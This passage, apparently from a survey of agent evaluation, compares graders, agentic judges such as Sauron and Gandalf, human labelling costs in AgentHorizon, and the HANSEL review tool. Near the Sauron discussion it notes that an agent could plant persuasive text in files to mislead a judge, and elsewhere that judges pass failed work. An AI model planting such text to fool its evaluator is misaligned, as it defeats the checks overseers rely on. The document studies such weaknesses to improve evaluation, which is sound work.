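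Hand-written rules can fail in the same way. In *Reason Less, Verify More*, Reddy, Challaram and Basu (2026) wrote four rules to block forbidden changes to airline bookings. One was right all 161 times it blocked an action, while another was right only 5% of the time.

Planting errors is a good way to find weak checks. *Who Grades the Graders?* (Shi, Sharma and colleagues, 2026) describes such a test at the data company Scale AI, on programs that grade documents and spreadsheets made by agents. Coding models had written 603 of these programs, and all of them gave the reference answer full marks. The team then changed the most important number in the reference document for each of 38 tasks. None of the 38 programs failed the altered document. Twenty-five still gave full marks, and the other 13 detected the error but deducted at most 10.7%, because the wrong number was one item among many.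 Shi and colleagues recommend failing the whole document if a key fact is wrong. The same test would work on traces. An evaluator could delete a required lookup from a log and see whether the verdict changes.

Programs do score consistently. Shi and colleagues gave their production judge three identical copies of one output, and it scored them 0.0, 0.125 and 0.175. The program gave all three the same score. Programs are also cheap to run, so a developer can repeat every check whenever the agent changes.

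### What a program cannot grade

A program can check only what the log contains. If a developer puts a document into the agent's instructions before the run, no tool call records that the agent read it. GroundEval also cannot test an agent without an adapter for the software the agent runs on. The paper treats this as a gap in coverage that new adapters can fill, but an adapter cannot help with an agent whose tool calls nobody can inspect.

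Open-ended reasoning is harder to check by program. In one Counterfactual question, the agent had to decide whether a summary of an outside contact would have existed if three employees had not opened an incident. The agent read the incident ticket, which named a Slack thread connecting the incident to the contact, but never opened the thread. It then argued that the incident and the contact concerned unrelated technical problems, so neither had caused the other. The program marked this wrong because the configuration declares that the incident led to the contact. The program could not assess the argument itself, and in a real company, people might disagree about whether the link was causal.

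GroundEval partly solves this by making the agent name the cause and the connecting event in separate fields, which a program can grade. It also prints the agent's commentary beside its tool calls for a person to inspect, although the commentary may not reflect how the agent reached its answer.

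## Judges that search for evidence

GroundEval's program cannot assess an open-ended argument, and a judge that only reads a transcript may accept whatever the agent wrote about itself. An agentic judge can look for evidence before it decides. *Evidence-First Agentic Verification* (Sanayei, Dumitru and colleagues, 2026) presents one called Sauron, which grades runs against a rubric, a list of pass-or-fail criteria. A separate check must confirm Sauron's evidence before Sauron can rule.

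In their main example, a user asks a personal assistant to track February spending and update a report on saving for a house. The agent replies only that it has updated the report. The trace has 51 events and the rubric has 30 criteria, including these:

- The stored savings goal is $20,000.
- The Amazon total in the saved report matches the account data that the agent retrieved.
- The agent looked up the Chase bank account before reporting the total.

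### What counts as evidence

A model called the investigator searches the trace, the files and the final state of the environment with read-only tools. It then proposes claims. Each claim must have one of 12 evidence types and a pointer to its source:

| Subject | What the claim can state | Required pointer |
|---|---|---|
| Tool calls | The agent called a tool, never called it, or gave it certain inputs | The logged call, or the name of the absent tool |
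| Order | One event came before another | Exactly two events |
| Environment | A value is stored, or an action changed it | The value's location, plus the action if there was one |
| Files | A file contains a value or has a certain structure | The file, or the output of code run on it |
| Text | A logged event or the final response contains something | The event or the response |
| Conflict | The agent's record and the final state disagree | A source on each side |
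| Omission | The agent skipped a required action | For example, an absent tool call or a missing value |

The evidence verifier fetches the cited source again and checks the claim against it. A program checks exact claims, such as a stored value or the order of two events. Claims that need interpretation go to a model that sees only the claim and the source, so the investigator's reasoning cannot affect its judgment. If a claim fails, the investigator gets the reason and can revise the claim.

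### Budgets and groups

Before the search begins, a smaller model, GPT-5.6 Luna, groups criteria that probably need the same evidence, with at most 12 in a group. One investigator handles each group, and its budget depends on the number of criteria, n:

turns = min(20 + 7.5n, 60)

trace searches = 20 + 10n

tokens = 250,000 + 150,000n

For a group of three criteria, the investigator gets 42 turns, 50 searches of the trace and 700,000 tokens. Its time, event reads and file inspections are also limited. Every group of six or more gets 60 turns, so a full group of 12 has only five per criterion. Each tool response is limited to 24,000 characters, which keeps a long trace from filling the investigator's context.

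### From a criterion to a verdict

The Amazon criterion goes through these stages:

| Stage | What happens |
|---|---|
| Grouping | The planner puts it with the Chase criterion, since both need the Chase account data |
| Search | The investigator finds $1,147 in the saved report and $1,832.48 in the account data |
| Verification | The evidence verifier checks both figures against their sources |
| Verdict | The criterion is unmet, because the figures differ |
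| Receipt | Sauron saves the verdict with the verified claims and their sources |

The investigator can reuse the account lookup for the Chase criterion, but each criterion gets its own verdict. A proposed verdict of "met" or "unmet" needs at least one verified claim. If a criterion covers a whole set, such as "every subscription", evidence about a few items is not enough for "met". By default, a separate model checks this only in groups of eight or more.

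Sauron cannot abstain, so if the budget runs out, it marks any undecided criterion as unmet and notes that evidence was missing. This is a cautious rule for accepting work, but anyone using the verdicts to diagnose an agent would have to separate these cases from proven failures.

### Outcome and process criteria

Sanayei and colleagues tested Sauron on 100 episodes from a collection of 700, with equal numbers from each band of trace length and rubric size. Claude Opus 4.8 was the agent in every episode. Two annotators independently graded each episode with full access to the trace, files and environment, and a senior annotator settled their disagreements. The first two annotators agreed on 95% of the 2,586 criteria. About 30% of the final labels are "unmet". If each of the two annotators used that label at the same rate, chance agreement was about 0.58 and Cohen's kappa about 0.88.

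Gemini 3.7 Flash classified each criterion from its text, based on the hardest evidence it required. A criterion was about the outcome if the final response, files or environment would be enough to judge it. It was about process if judging it required knowing which tools the agent used, in what order it acted, how it produced a value, or whether its claims matched what had happened. This gave 2,175 outcome criteria and 411 process criteria. A manual review of 200 labels agreed with 99% of them.

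The savings goal is an outcome criterion because anyone can read the stored value after the run. A lookup changes no data, so the final state may not show when the agent looked up the Chase account. A judge has to check the timing in the trace or trust what the agent reports.

Sanayei and colleagues compared Sauron with four other judges, all running GPT-5.6 Sol. The strongest was Gandalf, an agentic judge from *Verifying Agents in Rubric-Graded Environments* (2026). The F1 scores in the table measure how well each judge identified unmet criteria.

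| Judge | What it could inspect besides the final response | F1, process | F1, outcome | Cost per episode |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sauron | Final state and trace | 0.97 | 0.96 | $2.98 |
| Gandalf | Final state | 0.90 | 0.93 | $3.88 |
| Archipelago | Changes to the state | 0.88 | 0.93 | $20.58 |
| Agent-as-a-Judge | Final state and trace | 0.82 | 0.46 | $2.35 |
| Autorubric | Nothing | 0.77 | 0.61 | $0.76 |

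Across eight models, Sauron averaged 0.94 on process criteria and 0.93 on outcome criteria, while Gandalf averaged 0.87 and 0.92. Sauron's advantage on process could come from its method or simply from having the trace, which Gandalf did not get in this test.

Autorubric did better on process than on outcome, even though it read only the agent's final response. Sanayei and colleagues suggest that a judge can sometimes infer the process from the response. Another reason is that process criteria were unmet more often. The published error counts imply that at least 40% of process criteria were unmet, compared with at most 28% of outcome criteria. A judge that marked everything unmet would therefore score at least 0.57 on process but at most 0.44 on outcome. Scores in the two columns are not directly comparable, but comparisons between judges within a column are fair.

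Using cheaper models reduced cost far more than accuracy. Sauron with GPT-5.6 Luna scored 0.91 on all criteria together and cost about 8 cents per episode. Gandalf with GPT-5.6 Sol scored 0.92 and cost about 50 times as much.

With GPT-5.6 Sol, Sauron disagreed with the final human labels on only 65 criteria. In 48 of them, it read the criterion more strictly than the annotators did. For example, one criterion required a report to give the next Amazon Prime billing date as May 22, 2026. The report gave "next billing May 22", which the annotators accepted but Sauron rejected. All but three of the disagreements were about how to read a criterion, so better evidence would not have settled them.

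### Planted faults

The second test set contains 637 pairs of runs from other episodes. In each pair, one run has a planted fault and the other is a clean control. A fault might be a tool call deleted from the trace, a false claim added to the response, or a value missing from the environment although a tool had reported saving it. There are 13 kinds of fault, with 49 pairs each. The score is the share of faulty runs judged correctly minus the share of clean runs judged wrongly.

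| Judge | Faults detected | False alarms | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sauron | 97% | 2% | 0.95 |
| Autorubric, given the trace | 84% | 13% | 0.71 |
| Gandalf, given the trace | 74% | 7% | 0.67 |
| Agent-as-a-Judge | 78% | 42% | 0.36 |
| Gandalf | 52% | 43% | 0.09 |
| Archipelago | 58% | 50% | 0.08 |
| Autorubric | 51% | 68% | −0.17 |

For one kind of fault, a service error the agent did not cause, the correct verdict is "met" for both versions. A judge that always answered "met" would score 1 on that kind and 0 on the other 12, for an average of 0.08. Archipelago and Gandalf without the trace did about as well as such a judge would.

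The trace helped Gandalf and Autorubric a lot, but both still scored well below Sauron. Some of the remaining gap is hard to interpret. When the fault was an altered value in the environment, Autorubric scored −0.94 even with the trace, so it accepted nearly every faulty version and rejected nearly every clean one. Autorubric has no access to the environment, so it should have scored close to 0 if the two versions otherwise looked the same to it. Something else in its input must have led it to the wrong answer, and Sanayei and colleagues do not explain what.

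They also ran Sauron on TRAIL, where the errors are real. On the 117 GAIA traces, it found 73% of the places where annotators had marked an error, compared with 53% for Gandalf and 55% for TRAIL's own judge. On 31 software traces, it found 43% of the places, but got both the place and the type of error right only 10% of the time. These percentages do not fall when a judge marks places that the annotators did not. Sauron cost about $5.70 per trace here, roughly twice as much as the other two judges, because ruling out a type of error can mean reading the whole trace.

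### Which parts of Sauron matter

Sanayei and colleagues removed parts of Sauron one at a time and tested it on 860 verdicts. The full version had an F1 of 0.96.

| Change | Effect on F1 | Cost, relative to the full version |
|---|---|---|
| No access to the trace | −0.15 | 1.00 |
| Whole trace in the context, with no trace searches | +0.01 | 3.03 |
| No checking of claims | −0.03 | 0.60 |
| Each criterion investigated separately | −0.01 | 1.63 |

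Access to the trace made by far the largest difference, but 354 of the 860 verdicts were for runs from the planted-fault set, where many faults appear only in the trace. Losing the trace would probably matter less on ordinary episodes, where only 16% of the criteria concern process. Checking the claims, which gives the paper its title, added 0.03 and accounted for 40% of the cost. Searching and grouping mainly saved money.

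### Reading compared with acting in AJ-Bench

Sauron's judge works from a record of the run. *AJ-Bench* (Shi, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tests judges that can also act in the environment by opening web pages, querying a database or clicking through a document. It has 155 tasks and 516 trajectories. For tasks that involve files, databases or office programs, the software replays the agent's actions to rebuild the final state before the judge starts.

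In one example, an agent gave 9 August 2025 as the date of the latest version of a technical report. A judge without tools replied that it could not confirm the date. A judge with a browser opened the report's page and found the correct date, 19 September.

Shi and colleagues tested two models as judges both with and without tools. The F1 scores below are averages over the parts of each domain, on a scale of 0 to 100:

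| Domain | GPT-5 mini, reading | GPT-5 mini, tools | DeepSeek-V3.2, reading | DeepSeek-V3.2, tools |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Web search | 64.6 | 70.8 | 63.3 | 77.3 |
| Files and databases | 63.0 | 67.4 | 63.3 | 72.7 |
| Office programs | 52.6 | 76.8 | 66.1 | 80.5 |
| All seven parts | 59.0 | 72.4 | 64.5 | 77.3 |

Shi and colleagues describe the benchmark as testing information acquisition, state verification and process verification, but they do not score these separately. The web tasks mainly test the first, and the file and database tasks mainly test the second. No score isolates process verification. The judge for office tasks can reopen earlier steps, but it is instructed to put "result over process", and the labels record only whether the run succeeded.

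Tools helped both models in every domain. But Gemini 3 Pro without tools scored 75.1, above GPT-5 mini with them, so the results do not fully support Shi and colleagues' claim that their judges with tools consistently beat the best judges without them.

The F1 scores also obscure how often judges accept failures. Unlike Sanayei and colleagues, Shi and colleagues measure how well a judge identifies successes. On file tasks, tools reduced the share of successful runs that DeepSeek rejected from 30% to 9%, but it still passed 49% of the failed runs, about the same as without them. On one set of web tasks, tools raised the share of wrong answers it accepted from 21% to 36%. The error rates imply that 58 of the 129 file runs succeeded, so a judge that passed every run would have an F1 score of 62, slightly higher than DeepSeek's 60.3 without tools.

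When DeepSeek judged file tasks with tools, 56% of its errors came from misreading what a tool returned and 37% from drawing the wrong conclusion from the right evidence. Few came from failing to look for evidence. In one task, an agent had to move all files with duplicate content into a new folder, but it left one copy of each outside. The judge found every copy and noticed that a strict reading of the task required moving them all, but it passed the run because it considered the agent's interpretation "defensible".

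Tools are less useful when everything the judge needs is already in the text. *A Survey on Agent-as-a-Judge* (You, Cai and colleagues, 2026) compared judges on three benchmarks of fixed responses and found no consistent advantage for agentic ones. On JudgeBench, one of the three, the best agentic judge scored 66.7 and the best non-agentic judge scored 67.7.

### Who checks the judge?

An agentic judge is also an agent, so its trace can contain the same faults as the one it grades. You et al. warn that a judge may check the wrong claim or misread a tool's output and still deliver a verdict that looks well supported. Using another agentic judge to check the first would lead to an endless series of checks, because each new judge would need checking too.

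In one AJ-Bench task, an agent had to find a paper and rename it "answer.html", but never did. The judge confirmed that the file did not exist and wrote that the agent had failed to create it, yet the recorded verdict was a pass. Shi and colleagues suspect that the judge ran out of tokens or that the software picked up an earlier output. A reader would need to see the judge's trace as well as the verdict to notice the contradiction.

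More checking is worthwhile if each check is simpler than the judgement it tests. For example, comparing two totals in a receipt is easier than deciding whether an agent handled a month of spending properly. Sauron's verifier relies on this difference. A program checks exact claims, and another call to the investigator's own model checks the rest, so the verifier and investigator may share blind spots on those. The verifier also tests only the claims it receives, so it would not detect that the investigator had overlooked a second report with a different total.

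*Agent-as-a-Verifier* (Sun, Chen and colleagues, 2026) gives models even less authority. Models in six roles propose requirements, challenge them, run checks and review the evidence, but a fixed program computes the verdict. The role that turns the task into final requirements has no access to the agent's work, so the agent cannot narrow its own goal. A crashed or incomplete check never counts as a pass. Unlike Sauron, the system can return "unverified".

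Searching for evidence can produce results that people can check without another judge. One task asked for fast code to find a matrix's largest eigenvalue and the matching eigenvector, and the benchmark gave a solution full marks. The verifier tested 4,083 matrices and found one for which the code returned a wrong eigenvector. Anyone can multiply that matrix by the vector and see the error.

The system still depends on models to decide what to check. On 36 tasks where some of five attempts had passed and others had failed, it ranked a passing attempt first on 30, compared with 24 for a judge that used the same model but only scored the transcripts. Two of the six misses came from reading a requirement too literally, a mistake similar to the one behind most of Sauron's disagreements with people. In two others, the verifier based its checks on the state the agent left behind and therefore approved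 a failed attempt. Runs took about ten times as long when the system checked the agent's work along the way.

*VeriCUA* (2026), a judge for computer-using agents, checks requirements in a live environment. It marks a requirement unmet only if two separate checks agree, but one confirmation is enough to mark it met. This keeps a single faulty check from counting against an agent but makes false passes more likely.

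Judges with tools could also tamper with what they grade. Gandalf starts only after the run has finished, works on a temporary copy under a separate user account, and cannot change the agent's files. Sauron can read the original files but not change them. An agent could still leave text in a file to persuade the judge. Sanayei and colleagues acknowledge that such text could mislead Sauron's models, and they have not tested Sauron against agents trained to exploit it.

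## What human review costs in AgentHorizon

People still have to produce the labels that show how often an agentic judge is wrong. *AgentHorizon* (Lù, Vattikonda and colleagues, 2026) reports the hours spent on one set of labels and then tests judges against it. The benchmark has 1,373 items, each with an instruction, a recording of someone using a computer, and a single label for whether the recording fulfils the instruction. The individual steps are not labelled, but a judge usually has to examine them to get that one label right.

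Professional annotators from the company Turing made 850 recordings on Windows, macOS and Linux, without help from AI. The recordings total 166 hours and average about 12 minutes each. The median recording has 121 steps and the longest has 358. Each step has a screenshot and a logged action. Most tasks involve two applications.

### Turning good recordings into failures

For each pair of tasks, annotators wrote two closely related instructions, completed both tasks and recorded themselves doing so. Lù and colleagues then combined each instruction with each recording:

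| | Recording of task A | Recording of task B |
|---|---|---|
| Instruction A | Success | Failure |
| Instruction B | Failure | Success |

One instruction is to make a logo with a triangular accent in the graphics programs Inkscape and GIMP. In the 115-step recording that Lù and colleagues paired with this instruction, the annotator drew a pentagon instead of a triangle. The annotator then recoloured the shape and exported the logo as instructed, so a judge that looks only for a finished logo will accept the recording.

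This design keeps a judge from scoring well just by spotting runs that look unfinished. When Lù and colleagues withheld the instructions from Qwen 3.6 27B, an open model, it accepted 98.9% of the matched and swapped recordings.

The design also gives the failure labels a firmer basis than reading alone. The annotators themselves created the difference between the two tasks, whereas someone reading an agent's run has to find the mistake and can miss it. Rosset and colleagues had annotators grade web agents' runs, then showed them a judge's verdict and reasons. The annotators changed 16.6% of their own verdicts on whether the task had succeeded, nearly always from success to failure.

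Lù and colleagues sort the failures into three types. Another six have no type.

| Type | Items | What went wrong | Typical remedy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Critical mistake | 273 | The recording misses the main goal | Start again |
| Bad side effect | 232 | The recording reaches the goal, but an unrequested action causes cost, risk or exposure | Undo the action, sometimes with other people's help |
| Misunderstanding | 339 | The recording gets a detail wrong, without outside harm | Make a short correction |

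These type labels require more judgement than the verdicts do. For example, the pentagon counts as a critical mistake, although replacing one shape in a drawing sounds like a short correction.

### Where the hours went

Turing reported this effort for the 850 recordings:

| Stage | Hours per recording | Total hours | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Annotation | 4.00 | 3,400.0 | 56% |
| First review | 1.70 | 1,445.0 | 24% |
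| Review of the mistake category | 0.25 | 212.5 | 3% |
| Second review | 1.20 | 1,020.0 | 17% |
| Total | 7.15 | 6,077.5 | 100% |

Dividing the total by the length of the recordings gives the work behind each recorded hour:

6,077.5 / 166 ≈ 37 hours

Annotation accounts for about 20 of those hours and review for about 16. The recordings make up only 5% of the annotation time. The rest presumably went on inventing the pairs, setting up accounts and files, and discarded attempts.

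The original estimate was 1,960 hours, less than a third of the final total. Lù and colleagues attribute the overrun to extra rounds of review added while calibrating the annotators' standards. Those rounds cannot explain all of it, because annotation alone took 1,440 hours more than the entire estimate. Anyone planning a similar dataset will probably underestimate annotation as well as review.

Swapping the instructions reduces the time each label takes, because each recording can be used in two items. The 1,373 items took an average of 4.4 hours each, compared with more than 10 hours per task in Agentic-MME. If Lù and colleagues had kept only the 523 successes, each would have taken 11.6 hours.

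### Successes that reviewers could not confirm

The benchmark has 850 failures but only 523 successes, because reviewers could not confirm the other candidate successes. Of the 850 candidates, 388 passed the reviews without arbitration. The other 462 went to arbitration, and 135 of them were kept. Lù and colleagues dropped the remaining 327, or 38% of the candidates, because they could not resolve the reviewers' concerns.

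This rate is striking for work by professionals who had written the instructions themselves. Some of them may have made mistakes, and some screenshots may not have shown clearly that the work was right. Whatever the reason, the remaining successes are probably cleaner than those of a typical agent, so a judge may wrongly reject more good runs in practice than it does here.

Reviewers spent 15 minutes on each of the 850 failures and kept every one. A failure is easier to confirm than a success, because reviewers need to find only one mismatch instead of checking that everything is right. But reviewers who knew that an item was meant to be a failure may also have been quick to agree.

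The recordings from the 327 dropped candidates remain in the benchmark as failures, each combined with the other instruction in its pair. A judge could therefore reject some of them because of the flaw that worried the reviewers, without noticing the difference the annotators had planned. Lù and colleagues could test for this by comparing judges' accuracy on failures whose recordings also passed as successes with their accuracy on the other failures.

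They also did not measure agreement between independent annotators, and acknowledge this as a limitation. They did compare original labels with re-examined ones, but that shows only how consistent the stages of review were. Other work on computer-using agents gives a range of what to expect:

- In *Latent Failure, Distant Repair* (2026), pairs of annotators marked every item on a rubric. They agreed on whether a run had fully succeeded in 89.2% to 98.6% of cases, depending on the agent, with kappas of 0.77 to 0.88.
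- Rosset and colleagues' annotators agreed on success in 79.6% of cases, with a kappa of 0.57, before they saw the judge's verdict.
- Wan, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *SeekJudge*, chose 278 runs that their own judge had found unclear. An expert who had not worked on the labels matched them on 80.9% of the runs.

Agreement on AgentHorizon's failures should be near the top of this range, because each failure has a planned mismatch. Agreement on its successes is harder to predict, because reviewers doubted so many of the candidates.

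### How well the judges did

Lù and colleagues tested 11 models. They scored them by balanced accuracy, which gives successes and failures equal weight even though the benchmark has more failures:

balanced accuracy = (share of successes accepted + share of failures rejected) / 2

A judge that always gives the same verdict scores 50%. The main results cover a hard subset of 227 successes and 301 failures. To select it, Lù and colleagues had three open models each judge every item eight times and kept the items on which at most 18 of the 24 verdicts matched the label.

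Some judges received the whole recording in a single request. Others worked as agents, using tools to open the log and choose which screenshots to view. The table shows six of the models, with screenshot counts and costs averaged over the whole benchmark.

| Judge | Successes accepted, with tools | Failures rejected, with tools | Balanced accuracy, with tools | Balanced accuracy, single request | Screenshots opened with tools | Cost per item with tools |
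|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 71.8% | 90.0% | 80.9% | 68.6% | 11.9 | $0.40 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 65.6% | 89.7% | 77.7% | 77.4% | 30.2 | $0.62 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 76.7% | 75.4% | 76.0% | not tested | 7.8 | $0.66 |
| Qwen 3.6 27B | 75.3% | 65.4% | 70.4% | 77.6% | 6.0 | no API charge |
| GPT-5.4 mini | 67.4% | 71.1% | 69.2% | 66.5% | 8.4 | $0.11 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 61.7% | 31.9% | 46.8% | 60.1% | 1.0 | no API charge |

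GPT-5.5 did best and cost less than the other two leading models. With this many items, the 95% margin of error on its score is about 3.4 points, so its lead over Gemini is uncertain. On the easier 683 items, GPT-5.5 scored 92.6%, behind Claude's 94.6%. All of these judges date from April 2026 or earlier.

GPT-5.5 made most of its mistakes by rejecting good work. The same was true on Wan and colleagues' unclear runs, where it accepted only 70.3% of the successful runs, though 87.2% of the runs it accepted were successful.

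Some of the apparent mistakes may be errors in the labels. An item with a wrong label tends to end up in the hard subset because good judges keep disagreeing with the label. In one item, the instruction says which folder a copy of some code should go in. Claude rejected the recording because the copy was in the program's default folder, but the recording is labeled a success, and GPT-5.5 also judged it a success. If Claude read the folder's name correctly, a second annotator might well have agreed with Claude.

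### When tools help a judge

Eight of the 11 models judged the recordings both with and without tools. Tools raised the scores of four and lowered those of the other four. GPT-5.5 gained 12.3 points and Gemma 4 31B lost 13.3.

The amount of evidence a judge looks at is part of the explanation. The prompt requires the judge to open at least one screenshot, and Gemma opened an average of one out of more than 100. A judge that receives everything in one request cannot skip evidence like this. But opening more screenshots is not enough, since Gemini opened far more than GPT-5.5 and gained almost nothing from tools.

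Tools may also have let GPT-5.5 see the screenshots more clearly, because Lù and colleagues shrank them all to 512 × 332 pixels for the single-request test. Shrinking can lose small details, as in EVIDENT.

Qwen scored 7.2 points lower with tools because it rejected more successful work. It accepted 93.8% of the successes when it received everything at once but 75.3% with tools, while its accuracy on failures rose by only 3.9 points.

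The judge's score also depends on the harness, the software that supplies the tools and manages what the model reads. Qwen scored 71.6% in one harness, 70.4% in another and 51.2% in a third. A user who switches harnesses therefore has to test the judge again, even if the model stays the same.

Lù and colleagues also tested a judge with less evidence, using a different set of 524 items. With the instruction and the action log but no screenshots, balanced accuracy was 57.7%, and the judge accepted two-thirds of the failures. With the instruction and only the final screenshot, balanced accuracy was 49.1%, no better than chance. The final screen was usually enough to judge the phone tasks in CRATE, but in AgentHorizon the difference between two instructions is often no longer visible by the end. The judge has no score with complete evidence on the same 524 items, so it is unclear exactly how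 much the missing screenshots reduced accuracy.

### Naming a side effect

In one item, the person completed the project-management work described in the instruction but also posted a message to an all-staff Slack channel. Claude accepted the recording and GPT-5.5 rejected it.

Side effects were the hardest type for every judge to identify. GPT-5.5 had the highest recall, at 24.1%, followed by Claude at 12.1%. A judge gets credit only if it rejects the recording and names "bad side effect" as the type, so a judge that rejects the Slack recording as a misunderstanding gets no credit.

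The published figures show how much of the problem is naming failures rather than detecting them. GPT-5.5 rejected 90.0% of the 301 failures in the hard subset and accepted about 30. The subset includes 107 side effects. Even if all 30 accepted failures were side effects, GPT-5.5 still rejected 77 of the 107, or 72%.

GPT-5.5 usually detects that something is wrong with these recordings, which is enough to keep them out of training data but not enough for a company that wants to know which runs sent a message to the wrong people. Lù and colleagues also had the judges write short reasons for their verdicts, and scoring those reasons would show how often a judge identified the unwanted action but put it in the wrong category.

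### Real agents' failures in AgentRewardBench

AgentHorizon's failures are all near misses, so the benchmark leaves out agents that crash, stall, repeat themselves or gradually drift off the task. AgentRewardBench, a 2025 benchmark with the same first author, covers real failures. It has 1,302 runs by web agents built on four models, with expert labels for success, side effects and needless repetition.

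Real failures are often easier to recognise. Rosset and colleagues divided the AgentRewardBench runs by whether the agent had used up its allowed steps:

| | Labelled success | Labelled failure |
|---|---|---|
| Agent ran out of steps | 44 | 663 |
| Agent stopped by itself | 312 | 283 |

On AgentRewardBench, a rule that rejects every run that ran out of steps and accepts all the others correctly classifies 312 of 356 successes (87.6%) and 663 of 946 failures (70.1%), for a balanced accuracy of 78.9%. That is close to GPT-5.5's score on the hard part of AgentHorizon, even though the rule doesn't use any information about what the agent did. A good score on AgentRewardBench is therefore weaker evidence that a judge can check details.

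In the original experiments, no judge had a precision above 70%, so at least 30% of the runs each judge accepted were failures. Later judges are more precise but often have lower recall, the share of successes they accept. Wan and colleagues list one with 82.0% precision and 47.8% recall. The small model they trained for judging is more balanced, with 74.2% precision and 79.2% recall. In *To Jev or Not to Jev* (2026), general language models judged 292 of the runs from text alone, with 77% to 89% precision and 35% to 65% recall.

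The labels may account for some of the low recall. Rosset and colleagues re-examined 30 runs that the experts had labelled successful and considered 8 to be failures. A judge that applied this stricter standard perfectly would reject those 8, so its recall against the original labels would be 73% on that sample. The sample is small, and the original experts might defend their labels. But Rosset and colleagues report that annotators in AgentRewardBench agreed with each other 89.3% of the time, so high agreement within one team does not mean that another team would apply the same standard.

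### A budget for 10,000 trajectories

At AgentHorizon's rate of 7.15 hours each, reviewing 10,000 trajectories would take 71,500 hours, or about 36 people working full time for a year. We can estimate the cost using a wage of $50 or $86 an hour. The lower figure is the median rate advertised on the job board AITraining.jobs (*AI Training Jobs & Remote AI Trainer Jobs*) on 5 December 2026. The higher figure is the average that Mercor, which hires experts to train AI, states on its website, according to Fortune (2026). Neither includes management costs or a vendor's profit.

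| Work on 10,000 trajectories | Hours | At $50 an hour | At $86 an hour |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everything in AgentHorizon | 71,500 | $3.58 million | $6.15 million |
| All three reviews, without annotation | 31,500 | $1.58 million | $2.71 million |
| First review only | 17,000 | $0.85 million | $1.46 million |

Judging the same number of recordings with GPT-5.5 would cost about $4,035, assuming similar lengths and unchanged prices. The full human cost is roughly 900 to 1,500 times as high, but the comparison is unfair because the annotators also invented and performed the tasks. The first human review alone, which is closer to what a judge does, costs at least 210 times as much as GPT-5.5.

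Earlier work also found a large gap between the costs of human and agentic review. *Agent-as-a-Judge* (2024) reported 86.5 hours of human judging, or $1,297.50 at $15 an hour, against $30.58 for an agentic judge. At $50 an hour, the human judging would have cost about 140 times as much as the agentic judge.

The number of mistakes depends on how many of the runs are successes. This table assumes that GPT-5.5 accepts 71.8% of successes and rejects 90.0% of failures, as it did on the hard subset:

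| Successes among 10,000 runs | Successes rejected | Failures accepted | Total mistakes | Failures among accepted runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2,000 | 564 | 800 | 1,364 | 36% |
| 5,000 | 1,410 | 500 | 1,910 | 12% |
| 8,000 | 2,256 | 200 | 2,456 | 3% |

If the runs were split equally between successes and failures, and were as easy as the rest of the benchmark, the total would be about 740 mistakes instead of 1,910. The total for real agents' runs could fall outside this range, because they include obvious failures and messier successes than those reviewers kept in AgentHorizon.

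For a weak agent, more than a third of the runs the judge accepted would be failures, so its verdicts alone would make poor training data. People could reread only the 2,236 accepted runs. At 1.70 hours each, this would take about 3,800 hours instead of 17,000, but the 564 successes the judge rejected would still be lost.

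## Reducing the human work with HANSEL and Annotrace

People reading a trajectory spend much of their time on steps that turn out not to matter. In *HANSEL*, Zhang, Hwang and Nam (2026) marked the steps a person would need to check the answer in each of 96 web-agent runs, 22 on AssistantBench and 74 on Online-Mind2Web. They marked 297 of 1,177 steps, or about a quarter. Their tool, also called HANSEL, uses a model to find those steps and shows the pages to the person who asked for the answer.

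### What counts as an evidence step

An evidence step is one whose content or visible page state a reviewer needs in order to trace or verify how the agent reached its final answer. It may contain a fact the agent used, such as a price, or show how the agent searched, such as a query, filter or sorting order. Here is how the rules apply to an invented run, in which the user wants the cheapest student apartment in Detroit:

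| Step | What the agent did | Evidence step? |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Opened the home page of a rental site | No, this is only navigation |
| 2 | Typed "Detroit" in the search box | No, step 3 shows the completed search |
| 3 | Got a list of student apartments in Detroit, sorted by price | Yes |
| 4 | Tried another site, saw a cheaper apartment, and gave up on that site | No, the agent abandoned this search |
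| 5 | Opened the first apartment on the original list and reported its price | Yes |

Step 4 shows a weakness in the definition. Evidence steps trace the path to the agent's answer, even if that answer is wrong. The instructions for HANSEL's model likewise tell it to drop abandoned searches, which in this run would hide the only step that proves the answer wrong.

Two researchers independently labelled every step, with a Cohen's kappa of 0.803. Kappa rose to 0.878 when they compared labels by page, counting a page as evidence if it contained at least one evidence step, probably because two people can choose different steps on the same page. The work took about 20 hours, or 12.5 minutes per run. Who&When took more than twice as long per run, but its annotators had the harder task of deciding whether a step caused a failure, rather than whether it bears on the answer.

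### Live pages instead of a log

HANSEL gives GPT-5.4 the user's request, the final answer and the agent's steps, grouped by page. The model selects the evidence pages, writes a short title and description for each, and copies the exact text that matters. HANSEL then opens each page in a built-in browser, repeats the agent's clicks, filters and scrolling, and highlights the copied text in red. The reviewer can view the pages side by side or go through them in order.

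Because the pages are live, the reviewer can also correct a mistake on the spot. In one run, an agent looking for apartments in Detroit searched Highland Park, a different city, but set the right filter and sorting order. The reviewer only had to change the location to get the right list.

Reviewers can also learn from an empty display. When a user asked for the wheelchair-accessible bar nearest to a museum in Philadelphia, the agent wrote that it was "answering using domain knowledge". HANSEL would have no page to show for that answer, so the reviewer would know that nobody has checked it.

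However, a live page is weaker evidence than the saved screenshots in EVIDENT. If the page now shows a different price, the reviewer has to check the log to find out whether the agent misread the price or the shop changed it.

The model selected 227 of the 497 pages the agents had visited. About 182 of these were evidence pages according to the researchers' labels, and the model missed another 29. It also copied 532 pieces of text, of which 84% were visible on the page and relevant to the answer. Some of the others came from the model's own reasoning. Zhang and colleagues used the same 96 runs to design and test the tool, so it may perform worse on new runs.

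### Faster checking, but no clear gain in accuracy

Fourteen people each checked eight answers, half of them wrong, with up to five minutes for each. They used HANSEL for four answers and a simpler interface with source links for the other four. Both interfaces also let them open the full trajectory. If they thought an answer was wrong, they had to find the right one.

| | Source links | HANSEL |
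|---|---|---|
| Average time, when the person ended with the right answer | 168 seconds | 130 seconds |
| Right answers when the agent was right | 25 of 28 | 27 of 28 |
| Right answers when the agent was wrong | 17 of 28 | 19 of 28 |
| Average confidence, from 1 to 7 | 4.82 | 6.05 |

HANSEL reduced the time by 22%, and people reported less effort. Overall accuracy was 82.1% with HANSEL and 75.0% without it, a difference of four answers. If we treat the answers as independent, the 95% margin of error on that difference is about 15 percentage points, so HANSEL may have raised accuracy, left it unchanged or slightly lowered it.

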